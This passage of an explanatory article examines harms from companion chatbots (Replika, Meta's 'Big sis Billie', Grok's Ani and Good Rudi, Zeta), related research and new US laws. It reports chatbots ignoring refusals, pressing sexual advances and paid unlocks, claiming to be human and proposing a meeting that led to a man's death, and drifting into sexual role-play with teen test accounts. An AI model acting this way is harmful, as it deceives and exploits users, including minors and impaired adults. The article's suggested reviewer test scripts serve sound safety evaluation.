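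The failed safety features matter most to a designer, because these users had done what the app asked. Some had typed "stop" or rated the advances down. One had chosen the "brother" setting so that the bot wouldn't flirt, but it flirted anyway. Another paid for the romantic setting and found the bot far more aggressive than they wanted, since choosing a romantic partner doesn't mean agreeing to everything the partner might do.

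Users also complained that the bot sent blurred pictures that looked sexual, and that the app then offered a subscription to reveal them. One user got such an offer at the seventh message, supposedly because the bot had missed them. Replika could start sexual talk with people who didn't want it, yet its restrictions on free accounts could block someone who had a good reason to bring up sex. One user who wanted to talk about a "somewhat sexual" problem found that they couldn't even mention it without paying.

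These figures don't measure the average user's risk. Upset users are more likely to write a review, and most users never write one. The 800 reviews are about 2.3% of the negative reviews the researchers searched, and even in the worst month, December 2022, such complaints made up only 2.97% of reviews. However, the researchers didn't check all the reviews the model hadn't flagged, and they had already discarded the longest ones, which might have contained the most detailed complaints.

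The study doesn't isolate the effect of the persona's gender either. The reviews gave no systematic information about the gender of users or companions, and people complained about both male and female companions. According to a log that users compiled, Replika's companions began sending selfies around September 2022, but at first only female avatars sent erotic ones. Male avatars began sending them in December, when complaints peaked. Luka could use its own records to see whether complaints about each gender rose when that gender began sending erotic selfies, but the published totals combine the two genders.

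Complaints fell considerably after Luka restricted erotic role-play in early 2023, which suggests that the company could control the problem. News coverage at the time would probably have encouraged more people to complain, so the restriction is the more likely explanation for the fall.

According to Conger, Replika said that its bots were not designed or marketed for erotic content and that it did not allow users under 18. However, Namvarpour and colleagues reproduce advertisements from the summer of 2024 that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies.

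### Asking first and stopping reliably

Namvarpour and colleagues propose that companion chatbots follow affirmative consent, which requires agreement to be voluntary, informed, specific, easy to withdraw and free of undue burden. Users would set their limits at the start, the bot would occasionally check that they were comfortable, and a safeword would end any unwanted scene.

xAI's instruction to Ani was close to the opposite, but its worry that questions feel unnatural is reasonable. Someone enjoying a romantic story may not want the character to keep asking for permission. The app can ask outside the story instead, through a settings page that separates friendship, romance and explicit content and has the last two switched off to begin with.

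A safeword works best when it doesn't depend on the language model. Ordinary code can check for the word before the message reaches the model, switch off sexual content and keep it off until the user changes the setting. Matching listed words failed to block Luda's abusers because they were trying to avoid those words, but a user who wants to stop has no reason to avoid the safeword. The model should still respond to plain refusals, since an upset user may forget the safeword.

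A company that trains a bot on its users' ratings has to be careful whose ratings it uses. Suppose 70% of users want romance and rate flirtatious replies highly. A single model trained on everyone's ratings will learn to flirt with the other 30% as well. Training a separate model for each relationship setting would help, as long as users can change the setting without losing their companion.

### Big sis Billie

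In late 2023 Meta released "Big sis Billie", an older-sister character that offered advice and had the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. The company deleted it less than a year later but left a variant on Facebook Messenger with a picture of a different dark-haired young woman. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes how that variant talked to Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey.

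Wongbandue had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently become confused and got lost near his home. His first message to Billie was the letter "T", apparently a typo, and the bot began to flirt. He called it his sister and told it about his stroke. Horwitz found no point at which he asked for romance. When the bot declared feelings beyond sisterly love, he suggested they meet first and see, and it proposed that weekend.

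He asked repeatedly whether Billie was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the bot replied, and it gave him a street address in New York with a door code. On 25 March 2025 he set off for the train in the dark, despite his family's pleas. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

The conversation had a warning that the messages were AI-generated, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" appeared in small type under her name, next to the blue tick Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. A label can't do much when the bot contradicts it, especially if the user's judgement is impaired. His daughter told Horwitz that she could accept a bot telling her father what he wanted to hear, but asked why it had to lie.

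The case involves only one very vulnerable man, and a male persona might have treated a lonely woman the same way. But it is strong evidence about the design because the transcript shows which messages led to the journey. Billie started the romance, claimed to be human and suggested a meeting. The company would lose almost nothing by forbidding the persona to claim to be human or suggest meeting, since a chatbot can't meet anyone in person.

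Meta's internal rules for its AI products ran to more than 200 pages. Horwitz found nothing in them to stop a bot from claiming to be a person or proposing to meet. The rules also permitted romantic talk with children, but Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said its examples were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. Meta did not change its rules on romantic role-play with adults, and it declined to comment on Wongbandue's death. Four months after he died, Billie was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates.

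Ani's prompt encouraged something similar. xAI told the model to "be human" and to make itself "feel real and three-dimensional". A designer may only want lively dialogue, but a model could take these instructions as a reason to deny being a program. The prompt needs an explicit exception for a user who sincerely asks whether they are talking to one.

### Tests with teenage accounts

Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026, using accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. The testers tried the app and the website, free and paid accounts, and true and false ages.

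Grok's website did not ask for an age, so a teenager could reach the adult companions there without lying. In the app, a teenager could reach them by entering a false birth date. Grok also continued as usual when testers mentioned high school or being underage. It sometimes asked whether the user was 18, but accepted a simple yes.

Teenagers who were honest about their age were better protected, though not reliably. After long conversations, Good Rudi, the companion for under-18s, began replying in the adult companions' voices and engaged in sexual role-play. This also happened with Kids Mode switched on. A language model's early instructions can lose influence as a conversation grows, and this drift could explain the change in content. It is less likely to explain the change in voices, which a separate part of the software produces. The app may have switched characters by mistake, but only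 xAI could confirm that.

Good Rudi is a red panda, so the problem can occur without a female persona. The companions also treated teenagers badly in ways that weren't sexual. In tests, they responded to worrying feelings by offering their own company instead of suggesting a parent, a counsellor or a crisis line. One agreed at once to talk all night. The companions also compared themselves favourably with the user's real friends.

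Common Sense Media doesn't report how many conversations it held or what share of them went wrong, so its tests show that these failures can happen to a teenager without any technical skill, but not how often. An earlier account, from an X user in July 2025, was more favourable to Grok. The user could reach Ani in Kids Mode, but was stopped when they claimed to be under age or asked Ani to be under age, according to The Christian Post's *NCOSE demands Elon Musk's X remove Grok's pornified AI companion*.

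### Zeta and its young users

Zeta raises a different question, which is what love stories are suitable for a 14-year-old. Scatter Lab lets teenagers use it from that age, when South Korean privacy law stops requiring a guardian's consent for the use of personal data, but that law doesn't address whether the stories are suitable.

The dispute in South Korea is partly about what kind of product Zeta is. Scatter Lab presents it as interactive fiction, and teenagers have long read romances with cruel heroes and bullies. But unlike a character in a novel, the gang boss addresses the reader personally and answers whatever they write, and no editor reviews his replies first. Scatter Lab also retrains the model on readers' choices, so other readers influence how a character speaks to a 14-year-old.

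The Asia News Agency's report of sexual violence involving under-age characters is the strongest evidence against the company, and suggests that the mode open to teenagers wasn't strict enough. The company could train the model teenagers use only on choices that reviewers have approved, and limit aggressive romantic characters to verified adults, which would still leave teenagers plenty of stories.

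### When a character says it is an adult

Some companies treat a stated age of 18 or more in a persona's profile as proof that the persona is an adult, but users seldom see the profile and judge its age mainly by its face and voice.

xAI says Ani is 22, but NCOSE's *The Danger of Grok's New AI Companions* describes the character as a "very young anime girl". NCOSE is a campaign group that wants Ani removed, and people disagree about drawings in this style, which often gives adults large eyes and small features. xAI's prompt adds blonde pigtails and repeats the word "cute". These details don't prove that the character looks like a child, since adult women wear pigtails too. But xAI's choice to combine them with sexual behaviour is hard to defend, because it could easily have drawn an obviously grown woman.

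Some real women of 22 look 16 and have every right to a love life, but redrawing a cartoon takes nothing away from them.

A company can measure how old a character seems by showing people its picture and playing its voice, without giving its age, and asking them to guess it. The spread of the guesses matters as well as the average. If the average is 21 and the guesses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, about 23% of people would guess an age under 18. If the average were 30 with the same spread, only about one person in 700 would. A romantic character should therefore look well over 18, so that very few users take it for a child.

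The character's behaviour needs a separate check. School uniforms, classroom settings, childish speech and talk of strict parents can make a persona seem younger without changing its stated age. Users can also make it younger, as the NCOSE employee found when Ani described itself as a child. The software should refuse any change that would make a sexual character younger than 18, and keep refusing when the user rewords the request.

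Users write the characters on Character.AI, and about 5% of the descriptions in Kieserman and colleagues' sample of popular bots there included a character aged 13 to 17. That count doesn't show how many of these bots were sexualised, since a 15-year-old character may be the user's little brother. A search of the age field would also miss sexualised characters whom the writer made childlike in other ways.

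### What the companies answer, and what users gain

xAI did not respond when Conger asked about its safeguards. Grok itself told Desmarais that Ani's adult version required age authentication, but a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is not a company's answer and may be invented. In November 2026 the company, now called SpaceXSI, said that "protecting children is non-negotiable", according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. It was answering two states' lawsuits about images, and its statement blamed users who had worked to get around its protections. That defence doesn't fit the companion tests, in which Common Sense Media used no sophisticated tricks.

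Musk has argued, without giving evidence, that the companions will strengthen people's real relationships and even raise the birth rate. Alex Cardinell, the founder of the companion app Nomi, told Conger that many of its users are divorced or widowed, and that an AI can be a safer way to explore desire because users can withdraw consent "by just closing the app". Closing the app does end a session, but withdrawing is less simple when the app sends a notification afterwards, or when the user has grown attached and expects a jealous scene.

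Some people clearly benefit. A woman named Vivian, who talks every day to Ani's male counterpart, Valentine, told Conger that she had become happier and more creative and had gone back to writing poetry. Namvarpour and colleagues cite studies in which companions reduced stress and anxiety. Even among the complaints they collected, 20 reviews came from long-term users who looked back fondly on earlier versions of Replika. One described it as a listener "when I had no one else".

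These last users complained because sexual advances had spoiled something they valued. Limits on unwanted advances would have protected what they liked about the product. Such limits conflict more with the wishes of adults who want a sexual companion, but these adults can turn on sexual behavior themselves, and they lose little if it is off by default.

### Tests a reviewer can run

A reviewer can test whether a bot starts sexual talk by opening new accounts, choosing the friend setting and holding ordinary conversations about work, films or a bad day, without ever flirting. The reviewer records how many conversations contain a romantic or sexual message from the bot, and how early it comes. Finding none is reassuring only if the sample is large, because after n conversations without such a message, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n (with 95% confidence), which is 10% after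 30 conversations and 1% after 300.

The next test is whether the bot stops flirting when the user refuses. The tester switches on romance, lets the bot flirt and then refuses, sometimes with a blunt "stop" and sometimes with "I'd rather just talk" or "I'm married". The reviewer counts the advances in the next 20 replies and checks again the following day, because a bot may stop for a few minutes and then resume. Angry or sulky replies and lost points also count as failures, since they punish the user for refusing.

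The reviewer runs the same scripts on free and paid accounts to see whether payment changes how the bot behaves. If 20% of free conversations and 10% of paid ones contained an advance, about 200 conversations of each kind would reliably detect the difference. The reviewer should note whether blurred pictures or locked messages follow affectionate talk, and whether the bot turns colder after the user declines to buy. Cancelling a subscription can also show whether the bot pleads with the user to stay.

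In any of these conversations, testers can also ask whether the bot is a real person, suggest meeting, and mention being 15. They must be adults, and they should end the conversation as soon as the bot continues a sexual scene after they give that age. Some sessions need to last for hours, since Good Rudi's restrictions failed only in long conversations.

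## Judging whether the persona harms women outside the chat

Other people's use of companion apps could harm women who have never opened one. Critics of feminine personas make three claims about how this happens. The practice claim is that abusing a feminine bot makes a person more likely to mistreat women. The message claim is that a market full of bots designed as compliant young women reinforces a demeaning stereotype, however any one user behaves. The direct-harm claim is that people use real women as material for bots. Each claim could be true without the others, so a reviewer needs separate evidence for each.

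### Whether abuse carries over to women

To test the practice claim directly, researchers would have some people abuse a feminine companion and others talk to it normally, then compare how the two groups treat women. Nobody seems to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026, or a study that tracked companion users' attitudes to women over time. The closest studies cover only parts of the question.

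The most relevant experiment is in *How Human is AI?* by Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026). They had 200 Americans who supervised other people at work do two tasks with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to praise ChatGPT by telling it to feel proud of its answers, blame it by telling it that it should feel ashamed of them, express anger at it, or stay neutral. Each participant then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate called Jamie, who had forgotten to test a product properly.

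Among the 151 usable emails, those from people who had blamed ChatGPT scored an average of 2.21 for negative emotion and 2.08 for hostility, compared with 1.38 and 1.21 for those from people who had praised it. Because the assignment was random, the instructions probably caused these differences.

However, Bernays and colleagues report no such difference between the blame group and the neutral group. It may be that praising ChatGPT made people kinder, not that blaming it made them harsher. They also report no effect for the people told to express anger, which is closer to abuse than blame is. ChatGPT had no female persona, Jamie could be a man or a woman, and the participants wrote their emails soon after the tasks. The experiment therefore suggests that the tone people use with a machine can briefly carry over to a person, but not that it carries over to women in particular.

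The strongest correlation with sexism comes from a student paper at Durham University. In *Digital companions*, Arvidsson (2026) surveyed 401 British men aged 18 to 25 about "relational" AI use, which includes thinking of an AI as a companion or friend. Men who scored higher on relational use also scored higher on hostile sexism, an openly antagonistic attitude to women. The correlation was 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this shows that the two measures share about 19% of their variation. Loneliness, a more familiar explanation of AI companionship, had a correlation of 0.18 with relational use, which means they share about 3%.

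Arvidsson measured everything at one time, so the survey can't show whether using AI as a companion makes men more hostile to women or whether hostile men prefer a partner that seldom rejects or challenges them. Arvidsson suggests the second explanation but doesn't claim to have shown it. Arvidsson also asked about AI in general, whatever its persona, and didn't ask whether the men abused it.

Other evidence suggests that the attitudes come first. PsyPost's *Sexist men show a greater interest in robosexuality, study finds* describes a survey in which hostile sexism predicted men's interest in sexual relationships with robots. The participants judged hypothetical scenarios, so their answers did not depend on having had such a relationship. In another study, people who were abusive towards robots also wrote more abusive tweets in general, which the researchers attributed to antisocial tendencies.

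A study that followed the same people over time could help separate the two explanations. If men's hostility in January predicted how much they used a feminine companion in December, but their use in January did not predict later hostility, that would suggest that hostile men choose the product. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot once a week for a month and after each session described how they saw it. Researchers could add a questionnaire about women to this design, though a month may be too short for attitudes to change.

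### Play, release and fiction

Lima and Morisseau (2025) argue in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* that there is little evidence that people carry their behaviour towards AI assistants into real life. Users may insult an assistant as a joke, or to let off steam, as people do when they swear. Lima and Morisseau compare this worry with earlier fears that violent video games would make players violent, which researchers have since largely reassessed.

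The comparison with games offers limited reassurance, because Lima and Morisseau also cite evidence that sexist content in games influences players' attitudes. They are probably also too sceptical in arguing that nobody can measure abuse of chatbots because companies keep conversations private. Cercas Curry and colleagues had labelled messages from real Alexa users four years earlier. Lima and Morisseau's main point is still right, since a count of insults to a bot doesn't show what happens to women.

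The idea of release implies that people who insult a bot will then treat others better, which is a stronger claim than that the abuse is harmless. The emails to Jamie don't support this, since the people who had blamed ChatGPT were harsher than those who had praised it. But they blamed it because the researchers told them to, so they may have had no anger to release.

Supporters of the fantasy argument say adults can enjoy a cruel story without approving of cruelty. *Fifty Shades Flipped* (2017) tested a version of this with 241 men and 240 women, who each read one of four stories. Three were erotic and featured a dominant man, a dominant woman or no dominance. The fourth was not erotic. After reading the story about a dominant man, men showed more acceptance of rape myths (false beliefs that excuse rape) than women did. This compares men with women, so it is weaker evidence of the story's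 effect than a difference between men who read different stories would be.

One of the researchers told PsyPost that the effects were small and any change was likely to be temporary, since people had read for only about 20 minutes. A companion user may spend hours in a story and writes half of it. The extra time and the writing could make the effect stronger, but writing could also remind users that they are making the story up.

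Researchers could tell these explanations apart by adapting the email task. Participants would either insult a female persona or talk to it normally, then email a colleague with a woman's or a man's name.

| If this is true | Messages to women after insulting the bot | Messages to men after insulting the bot |
|---|---|---|
| People practise mistreating women | Harsher | Little change |
| Insulting anything puts people in a bad mood | Harsher | Harsher |
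| People release their anger | Kinder | Kinder |
| The fantasy has no effect | No change | No change |

Another group would have to insult a male persona to show whether the bot's gender matters. If surveys find a correlation only because sexist men choose feminine companions, the experiment would find no change.

The experiment would need many people. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs roughly

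n = 15.7 / d²

participants, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary). A difference of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group, and a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570. Showing that the effect is larger for women than for men takes more still.

Telling people to be abusive is artificial, so a companion company could run a more realistic test. Among users who had consented to research, it could randomly assign those who became abusive to a bot that objected or one that went along with the abuse. Researchers would then measure the users' attitudes to women months later. This would also test the effect of the bot's response to abuse, which designers can change.

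### The message of an obliging young woman

Companion chatbots might affect how a society sees women even if no user ever mistreats a woman because of one. The argument is that companies present chatbots as young women who are always available, always interested and rarely offended, and that people pick up ideas of what is normal from what they see often, including fiction and advertising. Women would then face those expectations from other people, whether or not they use the products themselves.

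The argument's first step is true of some products but not the whole market. Kuznetsova, in a commentary for Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the industry overwhelmingly targets men. The 2025 review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* says that about 75% of XiaoIce and Replika users are men, many of them in romantic or sexual relationships with female chatbots. However, New York Magazine reported that half of Replika's users were women, and Kieserman and colleagues found far more male than female characters on Character.AI. The argument therefore applies better to a product such as Ani, which xAI built around one devoted young woman, than to companion chatbots in general.

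The best recent evidence for the second step concerns what chatbots tell people about women. *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports four experiments with 2,774 American adults, in which a chatbot's answer contained a stereotype about gender and mathematics. Politically conservative women thought the stereotype was more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, apparently because they saw it as having a mind and trusted it more. Liberal women and conservative men did not show this effect.

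These experiments show that a lifelike design can make a stereotype more convincing to some people, including women. But the chatbot in the experiments stated the stereotype openly, while a companion that never complains conveys one only through its behaviour. The experiments don't show whether people learn from such behaviour in the same way.

The usual reply is that users can tell fiction from life, and many clearly can. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that people use companions much as they read novels, by joining in a game of make-believe. One woman who set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend said she didn't believe he was real, but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". Another compared her chatbot to romance novels, which people read knowing they are untrue.

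This reply addresses whether users are deluded, but the persona could send a message about women even to users who know it isn't real. Readers know that the heroine of a novel never lived, and may still learn from the novel what people expect of a wife. In the same way, a teenager may know that Luda is software and still get the idea that girls don't mind crude remarks. To test this, researchers would have to ask users about norms, such as how a woman would feel about a certain remark, and not just whether they think the bot is real.

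The harm may also depend on whether other people are watching. Lima and Morisseau argue that insulting a machine in private is unlikely to reinforce a social norm, but that onlookers may take sexist remarks to be about real women and can't always tell whether the speaker is joking. Lima and Morisseau cite a study which found that men who were already hostile to women expressed more support for existing gender roles after hearing sexist jokes. The Luda users who posted their sexual conversations on forums therefore seem a greater concern than those who kept similar conversations private. A company can't control outside forums, but it can choose not to offer a share button for such conversations.

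Some companies have instead made voice assistants challenge insults and sexist remarks. In 2022 Unilever's soap brand Lux created an add-on for voice assistants that answered insults with insults. In March 2024 Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid launched one with which Alexa explained why a remark was sexist. A calm refusal avoids two problems that Lima and Morisseau think such lectures may cause. Users may become ruder, because people dislike attempts to control them, and real harassment may seem less serious if an insult to Alexa is treated like the harassment of a woman.

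Some critics instead use the message claim to mean that selling an obedient imitation of a young woman insults women, even if nobody's attitudes change. An experiment can show whether selling one has further effects, but it can't settle whether doing so is insulting, just as it couldn't settle whether a racist cartoon is insulting.

### Bots made from real women

Judging the direct-harm claim doesn't require a theory of how people learn. In Massachusetts, a court convicted James Florence of cyberstalking after he used chatbots to impersonate a woman and hold sexual conversations with strangers. He gave the chatbots her employment history, her hobbies, and her husband's name and workplace. If users asked one of the bots where she lived, it invited them to her home address. The law professor Yvonne McDermott Rees describes the case in her Live Science opinion piece, *AI chatbots are turbocharging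 violence against women and girls*.

Some of the strangers may have thought they were talking to an invented character, or to the woman herself. Either way, she was at risk of them coming to her door. Florence needed little technical skill, because he could describe a real woman as easily as an imaginary one.

His was not the only bot of this kind. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found personas depicting real people when it examined five character platforms. It also cites an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate that people used Grok to create and share about 3 million abusive images, mostly of women and girls, in ten days around the start of 2026. These images came from Grok's picture tool, not from Ani, but the same company was responsible for the limits on both.

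A company can also harm real women without copying anyone. Abercrombie and colleagues note that people named Alexa have reported sexist abuse and harassment because they share their name with Amazon's assistant. Companies can reduce this risk by choosing an invented name. Luda's use of young women's private messages also harmed those women directly, although most of them probably never found out that strangers had received their words.

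A reviewer can test for this kind of harm before anyone is hurt. A tester who agrees to be the subject creates a character with their own name, job and photograph, and an address that belongs to the company. The reviewer then checks whether the software allows this, whether the bot gives out the address, and how long the company takes to remove the character. Someone without an account should request the removal, since a woman depicted this way may never have used the app.

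A company can forbid home addresses and sexual characters based on real people without preventing political satire. A ban on all real names would go too far, because satirists have good reasons to write about politicians.

### A report on chatbots and violence against women

*Invisible No More* is the most detailed attempt so far to connect chatbots with violence against women and girls. McGlynn and colleagues did the work in five months, ending in March 2026. They searched seven academic databases and the wider web and found 2,345 possibly relevant studies, but kept only 12 academic papers and 4 policy reports. They also interviewed 15 specialists in violence against women, technology and law, and studied the companies' published policies.

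The researchers lacked the time and money to interview survivors safely, but they did speak to organisations that support them. They also left out studies of men abusing chatbots, so their report doesn't test the claim that abusing a chatbot is practice for abusing women.

Their main contribution is four categories based on the chatbot's role. The last column of this table adds whom each kind of conduct could harm and how.

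| Category | What the chatbot does | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-driven | Starts the abuse, for example with unwanted sexual messages | The user, who may be a man |
| Chatbot-enabled | Helps a user to stalk or harass somebody | A real victim, directly |
| Chatbot-simulated | Plays a part in a scene of rape, incest or child abuse | Other people, if the user's behaviour or attitudes change |
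| Chatbot-normalising | Agrees with contempt for women or makes light of violence | Women in general, if people come to accept the message |

The categories help a reviewer see what a company has to fix. A bot that gives advice on stalking needs to refuse such requests, while one that makes unwanted advances needs different instructions. But the claim that all four are violence against women still needs evidence. McGlynn and colleagues use the definition in the Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention, under which an act must harm women or be likely to. A violent scene that an adult plays out alone with a bot meets that definition only if something like the practice or message claim is true.

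The writer Laura Bates introduced a rape scenario while testing the companion app EVA AI. The character said no and sounded distressed but continued the conversation, so its refusal became part of the scene. If people do practise behaviour on bots, they would learn from this character that "no" changes nothing. An adult may knowingly ask for such a story, but the software should then step outside it to confirm the request, because the character's objection can't serve as a safeguard.

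McGlynn and colleagues argue that companies' design and management choices produce much of the abuse, which they call "VAWG [violence against women and girls] by design". They describe several ways this can happen. Companies train models to please users, so the models tend to continue a scene rather than interrupt it. Character.AI forbids sexual harassment and pornography but publishes no rules for what its own model may do in an abusive role-play. Chub AI, a site for sharing characters, lists rape and incest among the options for creating a character.

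Chub AI's list is the clearest evidence of design, because the company chose to offer those options. The evidence about training is weaker. McGlynn and colleagues conclude that abusive chats probably influence later ones, because Character.AI trains its models on conversations and doesn't disclose any filtering for sexual violence. That is plausible, but the company may filter its data without saying so. An inspector could settle this by examining the training data.

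The report can't show how common the problem is. McGlynn and colleagues chose their main examples because each illustrated a kind of harm, and half of the 12 academic papers were about Replika, all using data from 2023 or earlier. They cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play made up more than 12% of requests, but that figure doesn't separate violent scenes from ordinary ones.

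### Whether users or companies are responsible

Companies often put the responsibility on users. According to McGlynn and colleagues, Character.AI's terms make users solely responsible, and xAI's policies make them responsible for whatever the model produces. This position has some merit. Florence chose his victim and supplied her details, and he would be to blame however well the chatbots were designed. Users who spend hours looking for a way past a filter are also acting deliberately.

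In Live Science, McDermott Rees answers that some chatbots repeatedly push users into unwanted sexual conversations to keep them engaged. "User misuse" can't explain these conversations, because the users didn't ask for them, and it can't explain why a website would offer sexual violence as a menu option. Even in Florence's case, a company could have reduced the danger by stopping its bot from giving out a home address, and Florence would be no less guilty.

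Voinea and colleagues offer a way to decide such cases. Under their standard, a company is morally responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and the company could have taken steps to prevent it. The company doesn't need to have intended the harm, or to be able to predict each conversation. They compare three kinds of fiction:

- A novelist controls every word before publication, but can't change the book afterwards or see how people react to it.
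- A game developer leaves some choices to players, but can watch how they behave and release updates.
- A chatbot company controls even less of the story, because the user helps to write it, but can monitor individual conversations and change the bot at any time.

Voinea and colleagues conclude that the chatbot company is the most responsible, even though it controls the least of what the bot says. Their reason is that it can see problems and correct them after release. They add that companies make their fiction "leaky". The app looks like the one people use to text their friends, the bot remembers what users have told it, and it may say that it missed them. Because companies deliberately make the fiction harder to recognise, they can't rely entirely on users to recognise it.

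Their examples are suicides and an attempt to kill the British queen, where nobody disputes that harm occurred. Their standard leads to different conclusions for the three claims about harm to women. A company that lets people create characters can easily foresee that somebody will copy a real woman, and it can search for names and addresses, so it is responsible if it does nothing. With the practice claim, a company can foresee abuse of the bot, as Scatter Lab acknowledged. But it is not yet clear that this abuse leads to harm to women, so it's harder to hold a company responsible for that harm.

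A prudent company might still act on an unproven risk when little would be lost, for example by making a friendly companion decline degrading commands. Dropping every young female persona would take away something that many people enjoy, so it would need stronger evidence that the personas harm women.

The standard would reduce users' privacy, because Voinea and colleagues want companies to monitor conversations in real time, and those conversations can be very intimate. A company could limit the intrusion by checking messages automatically and keeping only counts of the problems it finds.

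Studies that changed the design while keeping the same users would give better evidence about responsibility. The existing evidence is mixed. Complaints about Replika's advances fell after the company restricted erotic role-play, but in the chats that Zeng and colleagues studied, much of the harassment originated with the users.

A regulator could test several companions with the same set of scripts. In some scripts the tester would chat politely, in some they would ask once for abusive content, and in others they would keep trying after a refusal. If a bot becomes abusive during polite chat, the company is at fault. If it produces abusive content at the first request while competing bots refuse, the company has failed to take a precaution that its competitors take. If it fails only after long and skilful efforts to get past its limits, the users' share of the blame is much larger. The regulator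 should also ask for the company's internal reports, because a company that knew about a failure and didn't fix it can't claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

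## Meeting the rules on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, almost five years after Scatter Lab suspended Luda, and California's followed in January 2026. Until then, regulators had mostly used laws written for other purposes, as the PIPC in South Korea and the Garante in Italy did with privacy law. The newer rules mainly require companies to tell users that the bot is a machine, respond to signs that a user may be suicidal, and protect children. Which rules apply usually depends on where users live, so a company with users in several countries has to follow several sets of rules.

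### Notices and crisis plans in New York and California

New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, operators must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to a crisis service. Operators must also tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires this notice at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for violations, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703*.

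California's SB 243 requires a similar crisis protocol, which the operator must publish. But the operator must disclose that the bot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell the user that the bot is artificial and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the bot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, without waiting for the state to act.

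These limits don't cover flirting. A 20-year-old persona could tell a 15-year-old that it loved him without breaking SB 243, as long as it sent no explicit pictures and didn't tell him to have sex.

New York's rule would have required Meta to repeat the AI warning during Thongbue Wongbandue's chat with its chatbot "Big sis Billie". But neither state's law forbids a chatbot from telling an adult that it is human, as Billie did.

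Some companies may not know whether SB 243 applies to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* asks, for example, whether a chatbot's repeated dealings with a customer could count as a "sustained" relationship. This uncertainty is a problem for companies that make general assistants, but hardly for those that sell chatbots as girlfriends.

### What California will require for children

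Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits under-18s must then take reasonable measures to stop the bot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". It must do the same to stop the bot from claiming to be human or to have emotions, flattering a child excessively, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. The bot also mustn't suggest that the child needs to return frequently. Ani told a returning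 reviewer that time moved slowly without him, which could break that last rule if the user were 15.

By default, the app must switch off notifications and the bot's memory of past conversations for children, and limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Users aged 16 or over can reopen old conversations, provided the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. Much of a companion's appeal comes from remembering its user, so the children's version would be a noticeably weaker product.

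SB 243's duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows about users' ages, which gives it a reason not to find out. SB 1119 removes that reason by requiring operators either to determine users' ages, mainly from an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store supplies, or to give everyone the protections meant for children.

Operators also have to assess the risks to children before they release a new companion or substantially modify an existing one. A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. Replacing the language model would presumably qualify, but lowering the persona's age from 25 to 19 might not, even if it attracted more teenagers.

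Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently let its bot flirt with 1,000 children, the maximum would be $5 million. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue, but emotional harm has to amount to serious distress.

Independent auditors must check compliance by January 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption covers many startups, no matter how many teenagers use their apps.

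If a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute lets the operator either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is more flexible than Lecher's account, which says operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so these duties apparently end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements begin. A company would be unwise to remove its protections for minors during those months, since it would have to rebuild them by July and could still face other lawsuits.

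New York's legislature passed A10379, a bill on chatbots for minors, in June 2026 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains that the bill, if it becomes law, will require companies to use age assurance, which means estimating or checking a user's age. California's SB 300, which would have made operators block sexually explicit material, stalled when the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). Connecticut's SB 5 is mainly about protecting minors, according to Mills's *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026).

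### China's ban on virtual partners for minors

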